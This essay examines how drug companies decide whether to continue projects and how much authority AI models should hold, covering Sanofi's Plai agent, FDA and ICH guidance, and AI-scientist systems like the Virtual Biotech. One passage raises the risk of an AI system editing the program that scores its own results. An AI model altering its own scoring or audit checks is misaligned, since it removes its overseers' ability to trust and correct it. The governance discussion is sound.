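A committee can also make a good forecast and fail to act on it. Imagine a company that has spent $150 million on a drug. The next trial costs $90 million, success would be worth $500 million, and the chance of success is 12%. The company would be paying $90 million for an expected return of $60 million, so it should stop. The $150 million is gone either way, but executives may continue because they find it hard to write off.

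Psychologists call this sunk cost bias, the tendency to keep investing in a failing project because one has already invested in it. They usually study it with short invented scenarios. *On the Low Reliability of Sunk Cost Vignettes* cautions that researchers have rarely tested whether different scenarios measure the same thing. A person who insists on using an expensive concert ticket may not have the same motive as a board that refuses to cancel a trial, so the scenario studies are only suggestive evidence about drug companies.

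In The Medicine Maker's *Accepting R&D Failure*, Dennis Lendrem, a researcher at Newcastle University, described a 1990 meeting he attended about whether his company should apply to begin human trials of its latest drug candidate. The data did not look great. Colleagues who wanted to file at once argued that another toxicity study would cause a delay and might produce more bad news. The company also had a quota of applications to file that year. Lendrem thought it should either run the study or drop the drug. He calls his colleagues' attitude "progression-seeking" and contrasts it with "truth-seeking," a term AstraZeneca also used for the culture it wanted to build.

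Incentives can lead sensible people to continue projects that are unlikely to succeed. A manager who earns a bonus when a project enters phase 3 gets the same bonus whether its chance of success is 10% or 60%. If the result arrives four years later, the manager may already have been promoted. If the project is stopped, its leader immediately loses a team and perhaps a job.

Peck, Lendrem and colleagues (2015), in *Why is it hard to terminate failing projects in pharmaceutical R&D?*, discuss "quick-kill" strategies, which move the decision to stop a project to an earlier point in development, and argue that the main obstacles are cultural and organizational. Their seven-step plan includes rewarding good decisions instead of good outcomes, abandoning progression targets or tying them to quality, and letting staff learn how their early decisions turned out. The last of these would supply some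 of the feedback that Kahneman and Klein say experts need.

In a Chinese commentary that ipsvirus (2015) reposted with the plan in *终止新药研发项目为何如此困难?*, the commentator objects that the industry would have lost some of its best drugs under the plan. The first statin failed in its first animal model, and the antidepressant Prozac failed its first phase 2 trial. The commentator also points out that companies already stop about 90% of projects before human testing and 90% of the rest afterward, and doubts that anyone can reliably tell which of the remaining projects will fail.

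People remember Prozac because it recovered, but nobody keeps a list of the drugs that got a second chance and failed again. The value of stopping drugs early depends on what the company does with the money it saves. Suppose 100 drugs are ready for phase 2 and 28 of them would pass. A cheap early test wrongly stops 6 of the 28 and rightly stops 50 of the other 72, so the company runs 44 trials and gets 22 successes. At $21 million per trial, it saves nearly $1.2 billion, enough to test 56 more drugs. If it has that many drugs of average quality waiting, about 16 will pass, for a total of 38 successes instead of 28 on the same trial budget. If it has nothing else worth testing, it keeps the money but has 6 fewer successes.

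Peck and Lendrem write from experience in the industry and rely mostly on argument and anecdote. *Inefficiencies and Patient Burdens in the Development of the Targeted Cancer Drug Sorafenib*, a systematic review of trials, provides data, though only on one drug. Its findings suggest that researchers were good at confirming correct ideas about where sorafenib worked but slow to give up on wrong ones. They kept testing it without success in lung cancer, breast cancer and glioma, a type of brain tumor. The reviewers suggest clinical demand as one possible explanation, so bias may not be the only reason researchers persisted.

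Some failed trials are also worth running. *Why clinical translation cannot succeed without failure* argues that negative results improve our understanding of diseases and treatments. In the formula for the decision threshold, the value of this learning is L. A company that wants to know whether its committees have progression bias should therefore look at what they knew when they decided, rather than count failed trials, because reasonable gambles can fail too.

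### Sanofi's Plai

By its own account, the French drugmaker Sanofi has gone further than most companies in bringing a model into these decisions. Sanofi's *AI Across the R&D Value Chain* (2026) describes Plai, an AI agent the company developed with the software firm Aily Labs. Plai uses more than a billion data points from across the company to predict a program's research costs, how quickly its trials will enroll patients, and its probability of success. Managers can also ask it what would happen under different assumptions, and it answers aloud.

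Sanofi uses Plai in every governance meeting where it decides whether a molecule should progress. Helen Merianos, who heads portfolio management for research and development, compares Plai to a colleague filling an empty chair, with whom the other members can debate. It recommends accelerating some programs, based on medical need and the likelihood of success, and halting others because success is unlikely or the competition is too strong. These recommendations go beyond forecasting. Someone at Sanofi or Aily Labs must have decided how much medical need counts against the odds of success, and Sanofi doesn't explain how.

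Paul Hudson, Sanofi's chief executive until February 2026, told Edgecliffe-Johnson (2025), in *How Paul Hudson runs Sanofi's AI 'Fight Club'*, that when the committee on drug development met, he first had an AI agent give its view on moving a drug into its next phase. The agent compared the drug with others in the pipeline and with other uses of the company's capital. Hudson argued that it gives its assessment whether or not the executives like it, "because the agent doesn't have a career at stake." He also said that AI had proved better than Sanofi's staff at predicting what would happen next.

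Letting an agent decide directly addresses progression bias, because the agent gets no bonus for starting a trial and loses no team when one stops. Comparing each drug with other uses of the money also shows the cost of continuing, as Peck and Lendrem recommend.

But the people around the agent do have careers at stake, and if project teams supply some of the data, an optimistic team can still influence the forecast. Hudson said that employees are improving their work to avoid a poor assessment from the agent, but some of them might instead learn which inputs produce a good score. Having no career at stake protects the agent from bias, but also makes it impossible to hold accountable.

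Speaking first gives the agent a good deal of influence, even if it has no authority. Kahneman and Klein describe anchoring, in which people's estimates shift toward a number they heard first. In their example, people who first consider whether German cars cost more or less than $100,000 on average will estimate a price about $35,000 higher than people who first consider $30,000. That shift is half the difference between the anchors, yet people deny that the anchor affected them. If the agent opens a meeting by giving a drug a 15% chance, the members may settle on a lower figure than they would have reached alone, which is an improvement if the agent is usually right. A company that wanted independent opinions could ask members to write down their forecasts before hearing the agent's.

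People formally remain in charge. Merianos says that AI is imperfect and that company policy keeps "humans always in the loop." Among her reasons are that governance committees may lose trust without human perspectives, and that people can interpret nuance and recognize blind spots. She also says that Sanofi learned from its partner McLaren Racing to be clear about who has the "D," the right to decide. She doesn't specify who has it for a given trial, or what happens when that person disagrees with Plai.

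The most important missing fact is whether Sanofi now makes better decisions. Hudson's article, *Sanofi CEO* (2026), calls the agent's assessments a powerful example of how AI makes drug development smarter, but gives no results to support this. Neither he nor Merianos reports how often Plai's forecasts were right, how they compared with the committee's, or how often the committee overruled it. To find out, Sanofi would need to record both sets of forecasts before each trial and score them afterward, which would take years for late-stage trials.

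Hudson's departure doesn't settle the question. Sanofi's board decided not to renew his mandate, and BioCentury's *Incoming Sanofi CEO Garijo will need to hunt for growth drivers* (2026) discusses the change alongside the coming patent expiry on Dupixent, the company's drug for eczema and other conditions. Sanofi published its description of Plai a week after he left.

### Projects that nobody tested

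A model can learn only from the projects that people chose to test. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, call this the problem of selective labels, where past decisions hide the true outcome in some cases. The standard example is bail, where nobody finds out whether a defendant kept in jail would have committed a crime if released. Similarly, a drug company's records don't show whether the compounds it abandoned would have worked.

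Critics often conclude that the model must inherit the committee's biases. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) identifies two ways this happens. One is to train the model to predict the human decision instead of the outcome. A model that learns which projects committees advanced will learn their loyalty to expensive projects along with their good sense. The other is to treat every rejected case as a failure. If a committee always dropped drugs for a certain disease, the model would then predict that such drugs never work.

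Learning only from the outcomes of tested projects avoids both mistakes but can produce the opposite error. Suppose that, for new and familiar targets alike, half of all projects have strong evidence and pass 40% of the time, while the rest pass 20% of the time. The true average for both types of target is then 30%. If a committee distrusts new targets, it may advance every project on a familiar target but only those with strong evidence on a new one. The recorded success rate will be 30% for familiar targets and 40% for new ones. A model trained on these results with data on the type of target but not the strength of the evidence will be too optimistic about new targets, because the committee's bias kept the weaker projects on them from being tested.

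The comparison is difficult because the committee knew something that the database doesn't contain. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that in such cases the records may only place limits on how well an algorithm would do. Suppose a company considered 100 similar projects, advanced 60 and saw 18 pass. If it had advanced all 100, between 18 and 58 would have passed, depending on how many of the 40 dropped projects would have worked. Assuming that the dropped projects were no more likely to pass than the advanced ones narrows the range to between 18 and 30, but that assumes the committee has some skill, which the comparison is partly supposed to test.

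An exact answer requires two stronger assumptions. Among projects that look the same in the records, the choice of which to advance must have been unrelated to their real prospects, and each kind of project must have had some chance of advancing. Drug companies probably violate both assumptions, because their committees discuss things that nobody enters in a database and always reject some kinds of project.

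De-Arteaga and colleagues propose filling in some missing outcomes with the experts' decisions in cases where experts consistently agree. This seems reasonable if every toxicologist would reject a compound for the same liver damage. It works less well for unfashionable biology, where the experts may all make the same mistake.

The problem is easy to overlook in lending. Kahneman and Klein use personal loans as an example of a decision that algorithms should make, and they call the result an unequivocal improvement. Later research, cited in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), found that testing lending algorithms only on approved applicants systematically misrepresented how accurate and fair they would be for everyone who applied. A drug model that does well on projects that committees advanced could likewise do worse when a company applies it to everything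 its laboratories propose.

Experts never see how their rejected projects would have done either, so the missing outcomes are a reason to doubt both the committee and the model. Companies can recover some of these outcomes when a rival tests a similar drug or another company buys an abandoned one and finishes developing it. In the laboratory, a team can make and test a few of the compounds that its model or its chemists rejected. But testing rejected drugs in phase 2 would cost about $21 million per project and expose patients to drugs that the company expects to fail.

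Past records can support giving a model the power to stop projects that a committee favors, where progression bias would cause harm, but they provide much weaker support for letting it start projects that a committee has refused. A company can give a model the projects its committee advanced in the past, without the results, and see which ones it would have stopped. Since all those projects went ahead, the company can count both the failures the model would have prevented and the good drugs it would have lost. It can't run the same test on abandoned projects, because it doesn't know which ones would have succeeded. Once the model has the power to stop projects, the company won't see how those projects would have turned out either, so it will have to let some of them go ahead to find out whether the model is still right.

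## The case for dividing authority according to stakes and reversibility

A company that lets a model stop projects but not start them gives the model different powers over different actions. The third position extends this idea to every decision in a research project. Its supporters would let the model act alone where a mistake would do little harm and be easy to correct, and would require a person's approval for everything else.

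Yang, Yin and Wu (2026), in *Discovery Foundation Models*, treat capability and authority as separate variables. A model may design an excellent experiment without having permission to run it, while a laboratory robot may run a fixed protocol without any say over the research question. They would therefore grant permission for specific actions in specific settings instead of giving the whole system a single autonomy score. Low-risk code could run automatically within limits on computing power and network access, but a person might have to approve the use of sensitive data, scarce materials or physical instruments. Permission earned in one laboratory would not automatically apply in another, and people could withdraw it if the model's performance declined.

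Yang and colleagues are developing Zetema, a research system of this kind, and are looking for laboratories to work with, so they have a reason to prefer rules that let such systems operate. They offer scoped permission as a principle of governance, not as an experimental finding. Zheng and colleagues, whose 9A framework supplied the definition of authority, similarly suggest that organizations may delegate routine and reversible actions broadly but require stronger authorization for actions that are costly, risky or hard to reverse.

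### Five criteria

Regulators and researchers have proposed several tests of how much freedom a model should have. Five of them matter most in a drug project:

- the consequence of error, or how much harm or waste a wrong decision would cause;
- reversibility, or whether the organization can undo the decision, and at what price;
- the model's influence, or how much weight its output carries beside the other evidence;
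- validation in the context of use, or whether anyone has tested the model on this question and in this role;
- timely detection, or whether a mistake would show up while someone could still correct it.

Mistakes do less harm when they are reversible and when they are caught early. If an assay (a laboratory test of a compound) is uninformative, the chemist finds out within days and runs a different one.

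An organization can compare the cost of a mistake with the cost of having someone review the model's choices. Suppose a model chooses wrongly with probability q. A reviewer corrects a share k of its mistakes but also spoils a share m of its correct choices. If an uncorrected mistake costs L and a review costs R, reviewing is worthwhile when

[qk − (1 − q)m]L > R.

If q is 20%, k is 50% and m is 5% (invented values), the reviewer corrects 10 mistakes and introduces 4 in every 100 decisions, leaving 6 fewer mistakes. If a badly chosen assay wastes $2,000, each review saves $120 on average, less than the $200 that the scientist's time and the delay might cost. With the same model and reviewer, if a badly chosen clinical candidate wastes the whole nonclinical stage, at Sertkaya and colleagues' average of $11.8 million, each review saves about $708,000 on average, far more than a committee meeting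 would cost.

Validation has to be specific to the task and setting because skill at one task may not carry over to another. A model that predicts well whether a molecule dissolves in water may be useless at predicting whether it damages the liver. A model may also do worse on the same task in a new setting, for instance if it was trained on data from adults and is applied to children.

A model's influence on a decision differs from the other criteria because the organization chooses it. A committee can treat a forecast as one piece of evidence among many or let it settle the matter. An organization therefore can't use influence to determine whether to hand over a decision, since handing it over makes the influence high, but it can use influence to judge how much validation the model needs.

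### The FDA's seven steps

The FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (January 2025) sets out a procedure based on influence and consequence. It covers AI models whose output supports regulatory decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality.

The FDA illustrates the procedure with an imaginary Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in a clinic for 24 hours of monitoring after a dose. The sponsor now wants an AI model to identify low-risk participants, who would go home instead. It would take seven steps:

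1. Define the question. In this case, it is which participants are at low enough risk to do without inpatient monitoring.
2. Define the context of use, meaning the model's role and scope. The model predicts each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values, and its output alone determines who goes home.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish the model's credibility. The plan describes the model, the data used to develop it, and how the sponsor will test it on independent data, such as results from a different trial.
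5. Carry out the plan, preferably after discussing it with the FDA.
6. Document the results, including any departures from the plan.
7. Determine whether the model is adequate for this use.

The FDA follows its example only as far as step 3, because the right tests depend on the details of each development program.

Model risk combines two ratings, model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is how much the model's output contributes compared with the other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious the outcome would be if the answer to the question were wrong. The FDA asks sponsors to consider the outcome's severity and probability, and they must rate the consequence without regard to how they use the model. For Drug A, both ratings are high, so the model risk is high.

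In the FDA's other example, an AI vision system checks the fill level of every vial of Drug B, an injectable medicine. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample of vials from each batch, so the model's influence is low and its risk is medium.

A high-risk model has to meet stricter performance criteria, and the FDA may ask for more detail about it. If the model falls short at step 7, the sponsor can test it more rigorously, add training data or safety controls, change the modeling approach, or give up the proposed use. The sponsor can also reduce the model's influence by adding other evidence. For example, the sponsor of Drug A might add a blood test a few hours after the dose and send home only participants who are at low risk according to both the model and the test. The model would be no more accurate,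 but the sponsor would need less evidence to support using it because the decision would no longer depend on the model alone.

The FDA does not treat reversibility as a separate factor in this procedure. It mentions detection only in a footnote, where it notes that some risk management tools consider how easily people can detect a harm. An organization that wants to use all five criteria therefore has to add to the FDA's method.

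The guidance also leaves out many decisions in a drug project. It excludes drug discovery, and it excludes uses such as internal workflows and resource allocation if they don't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. Sanofi's use of Plai to compare projects probably falls under the second exclusion, at least when it only informs how the company spends its money.

The FDA has been slow to finalize the document. It was still a draft more than a year after the comment period closed in April 2025, according to Drug Discovery News' *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development*. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the departures of the FDA's commissioner, chief AI officer and acting chief information officer have raised questions about the future of the agency's AI plans, although the acting commissioner calls AI a top priority.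 Even a final version would contain only recommendations, so a sponsor could use another approach that satisfied the law.

### Other rules, and what they leave open

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and the industry agree on technical standards, has finalized a related guideline, M15, on using models in drug development. It covers many kinds of modeling and simulation, including AI. M15 came into effect in the European Union on July 23, 2026, according to the European Medicines Agency's *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026), and the FDA has issued it as final guidance in the United States.

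M15 uses nearly the same elements as the FDA's draft: a question, a context of use, the model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision. But when the ratings for influence and consequence differ, either one may dominate the overall rating. An assessor could therefore assign high risk to a model with the same two ratings that gave Drug B's vision system a medium risk. M15 adds a rating for "model impact," which measures how far a company's approach departs from what regulators normally expect. A simulation proposed in place of a standard study would rate high on impact even if a mistake would do little harm.

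In January 2026 the EMA and the FDA jointly issued ten principles, which the EMA published as *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026). They call for a clear context of use, validation and oversight in proportion to the model's risk, and scheduled monitoring once the model is in use. They also say that performance assessments should cover the complete system, including how people interact with the AI. The principles are currently voluntary, according to the law firm Jones Day's *EMA And FDA Align On Good AI Practice In Drug Development* (2026).

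The EU's AI Act barely addresses laboratory research. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The exemption depends on a system's purpose, not on how dangerous its mistakes would be. The law firm Simmons & Simmons concludes in *The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles* (2026) that even where this exemption doesn't apply, most uses of AI in a medicine's life cycle fall outside the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

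These rules set how much evidence a model needs, but mostly do not specify who must decide. In the Drug A example, a model alone determines whether someone who might have a life-threatening reaction goes home, and the FDA asks for stronger evidence rather than a doctor's approval. If the sponsor does include a person in the decision, the FDA wants the sponsor to test the person and the model together.

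For most decisions inside a company, and nearly all those in early discovery, the company makes its own rules about who decides. In drug manufacturing, however, the company's quality control unit remains ultimately responsible for the final product, whatever AI the factory uses. The older rules on human trials also require agreement from specific people, including the ethics board and the volunteer.

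### Writing down who may do what

The 9A framework provides a format for such rules. Three of its nine parts are activity, actor and authority. For each activity in a project, an organization lists who does the work, which consequential decisions it involves, and who may make each one. Zheng and colleagues distinguish the rights to propose, recommend, execute, approve, redirect, stop, reassign and escalate.

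In compound testing, a model might choose the next assay and a robot might run it, both without human approval. The project's lead biologist might have the right to change the model's search target, and the department head might have the right to raise the budget. A second AI agent might check the results for errors. Calling this agent a "critic" doesn't define its authority, so the organization also has to specify whether it can halt the work when it finds an error or only report it.

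Zheng and colleagues recommend listing activities in enough detail to show the consequential judgments. A company that lists "chemistry" as one activity and gives it to a model may overlook the point at which somebody commits to a single compound, but nobody will read a list of every transfer of liquid between tubes. Zheng and colleagues also acknowledge that reviews and records take time and money, and that simple assistance or mostly autonomous work may suit bounded, low-risk tasks better than an elaborate arrangement.

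The list should change with experience. People may review a model's choices closely at first and less often as evidence of its reliability accumulates, while repeated failures are a reason to return a decision to people. Changing the list is consequential, so the organization has to decide who may do it. Otherwise a project team could remove an approval requirement it found inconvenient.

### Five decisions in a drug project

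The criteria give different answers at different points in the same project.

| Decision | What a mistake could cost | Criterion that settles it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking a compound library | A wasted batch, or a good compound left untested | Reversibility | The model, using an objective set by people |
| Choosing the next assay | A few days and some materials | Timely detection | The model, within a budget |
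| Nominating a clinical candidate | About $11.8 million and 31 months | Validation | A research committee, informed by the model |
| Setting the first human dose | A volunteer's health or life | Consequence | People; the model may only delay or lower a dose |
| Ending a phase 3 program | An effective drug | Reversibility | Senior executives; the model may call for a review |

A model can rank a library of compounds on its own because the compounds it ranks low are still in storage. If the first batch disappoints, the team can improve the model and rank the library again. The difficulty of detecting errors in time counts against delegation here, since nobody notices a good compound that the model ranks 40,000th. But testing a small random sample from the bottom of the list costs little and shows roughly how often this happens.

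Choosing the next assay is also safe to delegate, because the result arrives within days and informs the following choice. But if the assay would use up the last of a patient's tumor sample, a person should approve it, even though the model and the activity are the same, because the action is irreversible and the laboratory has only one chance.

Nominating a clinical candidate is harder to reverse, although the company can switch to a second compound and no volunteer has yet taken the drug. The main obstacle to letting a model decide is that it hasn't been validated for this decision. Suppose a company nominates six candidates a year and waits at least 31 months to learn how each turned out. After five years it would have about 14 results, too few to reliably tell a model that is right 70% of the time from one that is right half the time. The committee can still use models that have passed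 tests on narrower questions, such as how quickly the body clears a compound. If several companies pooled their records and a model did well on them, the case for keeping this decision with the committee would weaken.

A person should decide the first human dose, even if the model has an excellent record, because a mistake could harm the volunteer and someone must be accountable to them. A model may still calculate the dose, and in many trials, statistical rules already guide later increases. The company can also let a model delay or lower a dose but never raise one.

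Ending a phase 3 program is hard to undo, which is a reason for humans to make the decision, but progression bias is a reason not to leave it to executives alone. Splitting the decision can help with both problems. A model could pause enrollment for a week after a worrying safety signal, since a pause is easy to undo, but only people could end the program. If the forecast fell below the company's threshold, the model could also trigger a mandatory meeting where the executives had to give written reasons for continuing.

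### Small choices that add up

Reversible choices can add up to an irreversible one. Suppose a model narrows down a set of molecules over 40 rounds, with a 2% chance of discarding the best one in each round. Each round looks safe to delegate on its own, yet the best molecule has only about a 45% chance (0.98⁴⁰) of surviving all 40. The team could return to any molecule it dropped, but it wouldn't know which one to choose.

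A team can also become committed to a research direction without anyone deciding on it. After a year of following a model's suggestions, it may find that nearly all its data, patents and manufacturing experience concern a single family of molecules. Early on, the team could have changed direction after any batch and lost little work, but changing now would mean giving up most of the year's work.

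An organization can apply the criteria of stakes and reversibility to the whole series of choices. It might let the model choose each batch but require a person to review the project's direction every ten rounds, or whenever the model has spent a certain amount. Zheng and colleagues suggest that concentrating human approval on consequential decisions may also reduce routine checking.

Yang and colleagues worry especially about choices that affect the evidence a system will see later. A flawed simulator can lead it to run the wrong experiments, whose results then become its new data. They would put stricter controls on actions with a larger "radius of effect." A temporary analysis script affects one line of work, while a change to the program that scores results affects every later choice. A one-line edit to that program takes seconds to undo, but it may need more scrutiny than a thousand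 choices of which compound to test. Yang and colleagues would also keep audit records, permission limits and the means of reversing changes separate from the parts that the system can modify.

### Who rates the stakes

People have to judge how serious a mistake would be, and they may disagree. The FDA acknowledges that assessing model risk takes expertise and judgment from sponsors as well as the agency. A sponsor has a reason to prefer a low rating, because it would then need less evidence. If Drug A's reaction killed one participant in 5,000, the sponsor might emphasize how rare the reaction was, while the FDA might emphasize how severe it was. The guidance calls for considering both but gives no formula for combining them. M15 requires a written justification for every rating, which a regulator can then challenge. In early discovery, regulators usually don't see the ratings.

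Rudner's argument therefore applies to this position too. Research still requires value judgments under these criteria, but an organization can make some of them in advance, for a whole class of decisions, and let other people examine them.

A decision's stakes and reversibility also depend on whose losses count. A company that shelves a drug for a rare disease may lose little and can revive the project in five years, but the decision is irreversible for patients who will die in two. If the company considers only its own budget, it may conclude that a model can make the decision alone.

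Influence is easy to misjudge as well. A company may record a model's forecast as one of five inputs, even though its committee has never departed from the forecast in 200 decisions. The members may have had good grounds for agreeing each time, or they may have stopped checking, in which case the model's influence is high regardless of how the company recorded it.

### When the criteria disagree

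Suppose the Drug A model has been right in thousands of comparable cases. That record supports letting the model decide who goes home, but the possible consequence of a mistake is a reason to ask a doctor. Zheng and colleagues would consider stronger authorization for such a risky action, whereas the FDA asks for stronger evidence, so a sponsor could satisfy the FDA without involving a doctor in each case.

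Whether a reviewer helps depends on how often they correct the model's mistakes and how often they overturn its correct choices. In the earlier calculation, the reviewer overturned 5% of the model's correct choices. If that share were 15%, the reviewer would correct 10 mistakes in every 100 decisions and introduce 12. Review would then lose an average of $40 per assay decision and $236,000 per clinical candidate decision, before counting the cost of the reviews. High stakes make accuracy more valuable, but they don't show whether the person or the model is more accurate.

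People may be least reliable on the decisions this position reserves for them, which is a serious difficulty for it. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, a chemist's intuition about assays deserves more trust than an executive's intuition about a phase 3 program. Yet dividing authority by stakes and reversibility would give the model the assay decisions, which the chemist has learned to make well, and leave the phase 3 decisions to an executive who has had little chance to learn how to make them.

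Supporters can reply that models also lack a long record on these slow decisions, and that someone has to answer for the harm if patients suffer. That is a good reason to make a named executive responsible for the phase 3 decision, but it doesn't justify ignoring a forecast from a model that has predicted better than the company's committees.

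## The case for AI systems that run whole research projects

Dividing decisions by stakes and reversibility still leaves people with a lot to approve. Supporters of the fourth position think this will hold research back once AI has made hypotheses and analyses easy to produce. An AI scientist, meaning a system of AI agents that carries out several stages of research, can generate more of both than anyone can read. If a person has to approve every step, the project can go no faster than that person can review the work. Supporters would therefore have people set the goal, the budget and the ethical limits, and let the system decide how to reach a result.

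Ross King of the University of Cambridge argues in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) that thousands of AI scientists could work together on problems too complicated for people to study unaided. King helped to build two of the earliest robot scientists, so he has a stake in the idea. Some developers have a more limited goal. Google's team, for example, writes in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) that it is trying to build a collaborator for scientists, not to automate discovery.

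### The approval bottleneck

This argument rests on a shortage of expert researchers. According to *Biomni*, which introduces an AI agent for biomedical research, demand for them far exceeds supply, so valuable data sit unused and many worthwhile analyses are never done.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how human approval can limit the gains from faster machines. Suppose a project has 100 steps, and one scientist takes eight hours to do each step and another takes an hour to approve it. The project takes 900 hours. An AI system that does each step in a minute cuts the total to about 102 hours, nearly all of it approval, and a faster system could not bring it below 100. If people approve only five of the steps, the total falls to less than seven hours.

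The argument is strongest for research done entirely on computers. Drug development can usually move only as fast as the work with cells, animals and patients allows. The nonclinical stage lasts 31 months on average, so canceling the committee meeting before it would save very little time. Approvals may take up a larger share of the time between trials, but companies also use that time to analyze results and prepare the next trial.

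The calculation also leaves out mistakes. If the system goes wrong at step 10 and nobody checks until step 20, the ten steps in between may be worthless. That is a minor loss if the system can repeat them in ten minutes, but a serious one if they used up a patient's tumor sample.

### Six levels of autonomy

King sorts AI systems into six levels according to how much people intervene in the research.

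| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No autonomy | Runs calculations and searches on request | Form the question, hypotheses, experiments and conclusions |
| 1: Task | Performs one bounded task, such as analyzing a dataset | Define the task, supply the inputs and interpret the result |
| 2: Workflow | Links several tasks and may propose hypotheses or experiments | Control the program and repeatedly select or approve |
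| 3: Closed loop | Selects, runs and analyzes experiments on a fixed question | Set the objective, the available actions and the limits |
| 4: Research program | Forms its own subsidiary questions and reports conclusions | Set broad goals, resources, ethical limits and review points |
| 5: Open-ended | Finds important problems and invents concepts and methods | Take no part in the discovery process |

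In a drug laboratory, a level 1 model might predict which molecules will bind to a target, and a chemist would decide which to make. A level 2 system would also suggest experiments, but the chemist would choose among them. At level 3, the system chooses individual experiments. King's robot Eve worked roughly this way in early drug screening, using the results of one round to pick the compounds for the next. The assay choices that would be delegated under the third position also belong at this level.

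At level 4, the system can change the question. It might decide that the team needs to know what the target does in the liver before anyone makes more compounds. People who want to set the goal and let the system decide how to reach it are asking for level 4. At level 5, the system would also choose the disease.

King keeps autonomy separate from ability, reliability and risk. A level 3 system might make an important discovery, and a level 5 system might produce trivial or false results, so a high level is not evidence that people were right to hand over the decisions. He also acknowledges that no existing system has the breadth, depth and open-ended autonomy of a first-rate human scientist, and that today's systems rarely decide which problems are important.

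*AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of research automation, uses a different scale, from L0 to L4, that ranks systems mainly by who checks the results. A system that goes from an idea to a finished paper without help is still only L2 if researchers must then work out whether the paper is right. The survey places Google's Co-Scientist at this level, along with The AI Scientist, which runs and writes up machine learning studies. It finds that literature searches, coding and drafting have been fairly easy to automate, while validating results and rejecting weak ideas have not.

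### The Virtual Biotech

The Virtual Biotech, a system from James Zou's group at Stanford University, comes closer than most to running a drug research project. Zhang, Eckmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Virtual Biotech*, describe a team of AI agents organized like the research department of a drug company. According to Stanford's *The Virtual Biotech*, the project's website, it handles a question in four steps:

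1. A chief scientific officer agent agrees on the scope of the question with the human user.
2. It divides the work among specialist agents, which have their own databases and tools for subjects such as genetics, single-cell data and clinical trials.
3. A reviewer agent checks the methods and claims, and can prompt more analysis where the evidence is incomplete.
4. The chief scientific officer agent combines the findings into a report.

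In its largest demonstration, the system looked for properties that distinguish the targets of successful drugs. The analysis covered 55,984 clinical trials and used 37,075 agents, each working on a particular trial. According to Spider's Web's *Mają 37 tys. pracowników. Nie zatrudniają ani jednego człowieka* (2026), a Polish news report, an agent first looked in ClinicalTrials.gov, the US public registry of trials. If the result was missing, it looked for a published paper, and then for other sources, such as company announcements and regulators' documents. It recorded whether the trial had met its goal and what side effects had occurred. The agents finished in about six hours, while a single agent would have needed about 1,839 hours.

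Human approval of every agent's work would have been a bottleneck here. At five minutes per agent, one person would need about 3,090 hours, or a year and a half of full-time work. The same person could instead check 400 randomly chosen records in about 33 hours. If 10% of those were wrong, the true error rate would probably be within three percentage points of 10%.

The person would still need to look for errors that the agents share, because all the thousands of agents run on the same language model. If the model tends to treat a trial that ended for lack of money as evidence against the drug, every agent may make that mistake. What counts as a success is also partly a value judgment, as Douglas's argument implies, and whoever designed the standard record made that judgment for all the trials.

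The agents then linked the trial results to properties of the genes the drugs targeted. Zhang and colleagues report that drugs aimed at genes active mainly in particular cell types were 40% more likely to move from phase 1 to phase 2, were 48% more likely to reach the market, and had a 32% lower rate of adverse events. According to Business Today, the agents identified a second useful property, whether a gene's activity works more like an on-off switch than a dimmer.

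The first result may arise because a drug whose target is active in only a few types of cell has fewer places to cause unwanted effects. But most of these drugs would still fail. By Chancellor's figures, a drug entering phase 1 has a 6.7% chance of approval, and raising that by 48% gives about 10%. A company could use the difference to rank targets, but the difference alone would hardly justify approving a program.

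### Why past trials are weak evidence

Like Chancellor's success rates, the 40% figure partly reflects what companies chose to do. If their committees already preferred targets that are active in few cell types, drugs for those targets would advance more often even if they worked no better. The figure for reaching the market is less affected, because a regulator also has to judge that the drug works.

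Genes active in few cell types may differ from other targets in further ways. For example, researchers may understand them better or have better tests for them. Business Today reports that the pattern appeared in cancer and in brain, heart, kidney and lung disease, so it is less likely that companies simply chose such targets mostly in diseases where drugs succeed more often.

The number of trials also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A successful drug may go through dozens of trials, all with the same target, so the 55,984 trials provide far fewer independent tests of the idea. Comparing many properties with past results will also turn up some that fit by chance. If 100 properties had nothing to do with success, about five would still pass a test at the 5% significance level.

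In a prospective test, researchers would record their predictions before the trials produced results, so they couldn't choose a property because it fitted the results. Suppose 47% of ordinary drugs pass phase 1, as in Chancellor's data, and 66% of drugs with cell-type-specific targets do, a relative increase of 40%. A study would need about 100 drugs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The researchers could use trials already under way, so they would mainly have to wait for the results. Success would show that the property helps to predict results, but not that the system forecasts trials better than experts do.

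### The B7-H3 proposal

In a second demonstration, the Virtual Biotech assessed B7-H3, a protein associated with lung cancer. Business Today reports that the agents found high levels of it in fibroblasts (connective-tissue cells) near tumors and concluded that these cells seemed to suppress the immune response there. The system proposed an antibody–drug conjugate, in which an antibody finds cells that carry the protein and delivers a toxic drug to them. It also listed the proposal's main weaknesses and ways to set the drug apart from competitors.

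The agents used only information from before January 2025. According to Business Today, an established drug company independently developed the same broad strategy in August 2025, and its drug later received the FDA's breakthrough therapy designation. The Stanford team called this independent validation.

The timing makes that claim doubtful. The FDA grants this designation based on early evidence from patients, and a drug normally spends years in the laboratory before any patient takes it. The company had therefore almost certainly chosen its strategy before January 2025, and the literature available to the agents may have contained signs of it. The language model behind the agents could also have learned about later events during its training, despite the researchers' date limit on the databases.

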